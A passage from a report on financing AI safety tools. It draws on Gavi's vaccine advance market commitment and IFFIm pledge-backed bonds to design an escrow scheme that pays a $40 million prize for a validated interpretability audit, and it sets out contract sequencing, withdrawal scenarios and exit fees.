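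Kremer and colleagues admit that they have only a partial comparison. During roughly the same years, Gavi paid for pneumococcal vaccine under an advance market commitment and for rotavirus vaccine without one. In Gavi's countries, use of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which also had worse shortages. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

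A comparison with one other vaccine can't settle the question, because the two differed in more than their funding. The economists who chose the comparison had also helped to design the commitment, though they did explain why they rejected other candidates. They also argue that the vaccine covered by the commitment was so cost-effective, at about $83 for each year of healthy life saved, that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the commitment. That is a good reason for a donor to take the risk, but it doesn't show that the money changed what companies did.

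The comparison also starts when each vaccine came onto the market, so it can't show whether the commitment sped up invention. It might have done so for the Serum Institute's vaccine, but that vaccine also received substantial direct funding. For a tool maker, the evidence supports using this kind of commitment to expand the supply of an audit that already works, but offers little support for using it to get one invented, which is harder.

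### Borrowing against future pledges

A group of governments may be willing to spend $40 million in total but unable to pay it all this year. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which also supports Gavi, was set up for this situation. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over many years, and IFFIm sells bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi gets the investors' money now, and the governments' later payments repay the investors.

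IFFIm is a British charity with no employees, and the World Bank manages its finances. Gavi says IFFIm has raised $7.6 billion from 38 bond sales. Between 2006 and 2020, IFFIm provided nearly a fifth of the money for Gavi's programmes. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* notes that some pledges extend far beyond Gavi's usual five-year planning period, which gives vaccine makers more confidence in future orders.

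The arrangement moves the risk of a broken pledge from vaccine makers to bondholders. It probably also reduces that risk, because a government that let down international investors could face higher borrowing costs. Rating agencies seem to believe the pledges. Fitch's *International Finance Facility for Immunisation* (2026) cites their binding nature in its assessment, and IFFIm's three credit ratings are all close to the top of the scale.

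Five governments could fill a $40 million escrow account in a similar way. If they borrowed the money at 4.25%, they could repay it over ten years at about $5 million a year, or $1 million each. They would pay $50 million in total, though the account would earn some of that back before the money was paid out. A bank loan would make more sense than bonds, since IFFIm's average bond sale raised $200 million and a smaller one would lose too much to fees. Each government would also need the legal power to promise money for ten years, which most US agencies lack.

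### A combined scheme for the $40 million tool

Each buyer in this report has weaknesses, but several buyers together could cover most of them. Suppose a foundation puts $32 million in escrow for an interpretability audit, and a safety institute tests the method. Four frontier developers each agree to buy two audits at $1 million per audit if the method passes, which adds $8 million. A procurement agency gets an option to buy a licence for $5 million. These prices exclude the cost of carrying out each audit.

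The foundation supplies the escrow because public bodies in Britain and the United States can rarely pay so far ahead of delivery. The institute isn't paying, so it saves no money by failing the tool. The developers' orders show the foundation that somebody would use the audit. Each developer signs separately and gets its own audits, which removes much of the incentive to free-ride.

The parties could sign in this order:

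1. The institute writes the test and signs an agreement to run it for a fixed fee. A second tester signs as a reserve, and an independent custodian receives a sealed copy of the planted behaviours.
2. The four developers sign contracts with the tool maker for their audits. Each owes only its own $2 million.
3. The agency signs its option. It should pay a small fee, because the tool maker is giving up the chance to charge it more later.
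4. The foundation, the tool maker and the bank sign the purchase contract and the escrow agreement, and the foundation deposits $32 million.
5. The tool maker starts spending.

If the deposit hasn't arrived within, say, 90 days of the first signature, every contract lapses. The foundation can insist on seeing the developers' signatures before it deposits anything. Once it has paid, it should have no right to take the money back because of anything a developer or the agency does. Otherwise one developer's change of mind could end the whole scheme.

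| Who withdraws | What happens | What a working tool still brings in |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation, before its deposit | Every contract lapses before the tool maker has spent anything | Nothing |
| The foundation, after its deposit | The bank keeps the money and still pays if the tool passes | $40 million |
| The institute | The reserve tester uses the sealed test | $40 million, perhaps late |
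| One developer | It owes damages, and the other contracts continue | $38 million plus damages |
| All four developers | Each owes damages | $32 million plus damages |
| The agency | The option lapses | $40 million |
| The tool maker | The bank returns the $32 million at the next deadline | Nothing |

The $32 million is set above the $30.4 million that a working tool has to bring in. With even odds of success and a three-year wait, it is worth $10.5 million today, compared with a development cost of $10 million. The tool maker can therefore invest even if it expects nothing from the developers or the agency. The foundation would spend an average of $16 million on the purchase and lose about $5 million in returns.

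The test is the weakest part, because safety institutes depend on frontier developers for access to models, and OpenAI helps to fund the UK institute's research grants. A developer that fears an embarrassing audit might press the institute to fail the method. The institute should therefore run the test on models it already holds, and no developer should have a say in it after signing. Only the bank has to receive the certificate, so a ban on publishing results wouldn't block the payment, but it would hurt later sales.

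Legal work for so many contracts could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is tolerable for a $40 million tool but excessive for a $4 million one. A smaller scheme could keep the foundation, the tester and the escrow account, and leave the tool maker to find later customers itself.

### Getting locked-up money back

Money in escrow can't pay for anything else. If the foundation finds a better project after a year, $32 million remains tied to a tool with an even chance of failing. Missing that project can be a bigger loss than the forgone interest, because the foundation exists to do good with its money and some opportunities are available only briefly. The foundation should worry about this more when a larger share of its budget is in escrow.

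Regular deadlines release money from projects that are clearly failing. Suppose half of all failures become obvious within a year. A quarter of projects would then end early, and in those cases the foundation would get its $32 million back two years sooner and could use it for something else. The average return it gives up would fall from about $5 million to $4.2 million.

The vaccine contracts worked in a similar way. A supplier had up to five years to build its capacity and had to report every six months. UNICEF could end the contract on 30 days' notice if it concluded the supplier was unlikely to be ready. For a safety tool, the outside tester should make that judgment, because a foundation that wants its money back may be too quick to decide that a supplier will fail.

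The foundation may also want to leave if circumstances change, for example if developers move to a kind of model that the audit can't examine. The contract could allow this for a fee, which the bank would pay to the tool maker from the escrow account. A tool maker that spent $10 million at the start and needs a 15% yearly return would be no worse off with a fee of $11.5 million after one year or $13.2 million after two. The foundation would get back the money left in escrow.

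Those charges are fair only while the tool has about an even chance of passing. After two years, a tool certain to pass would be worth nearly $28 million to its maker, so a foundation that could withdraw for $13.2 million would be tempted to do so just before the test. The charge should rise as the tool passes intermediate tests and reach the full price once it passes the last one.

An expiry date creates a similar temptation, because a foundation that wants its money back gains if the final test happens too late. Even an honest institute may be slow to schedule the test. The deadline should therefore apply to the day the tool maker submits the tool, and the bank should hold the money until the tester has given its result.
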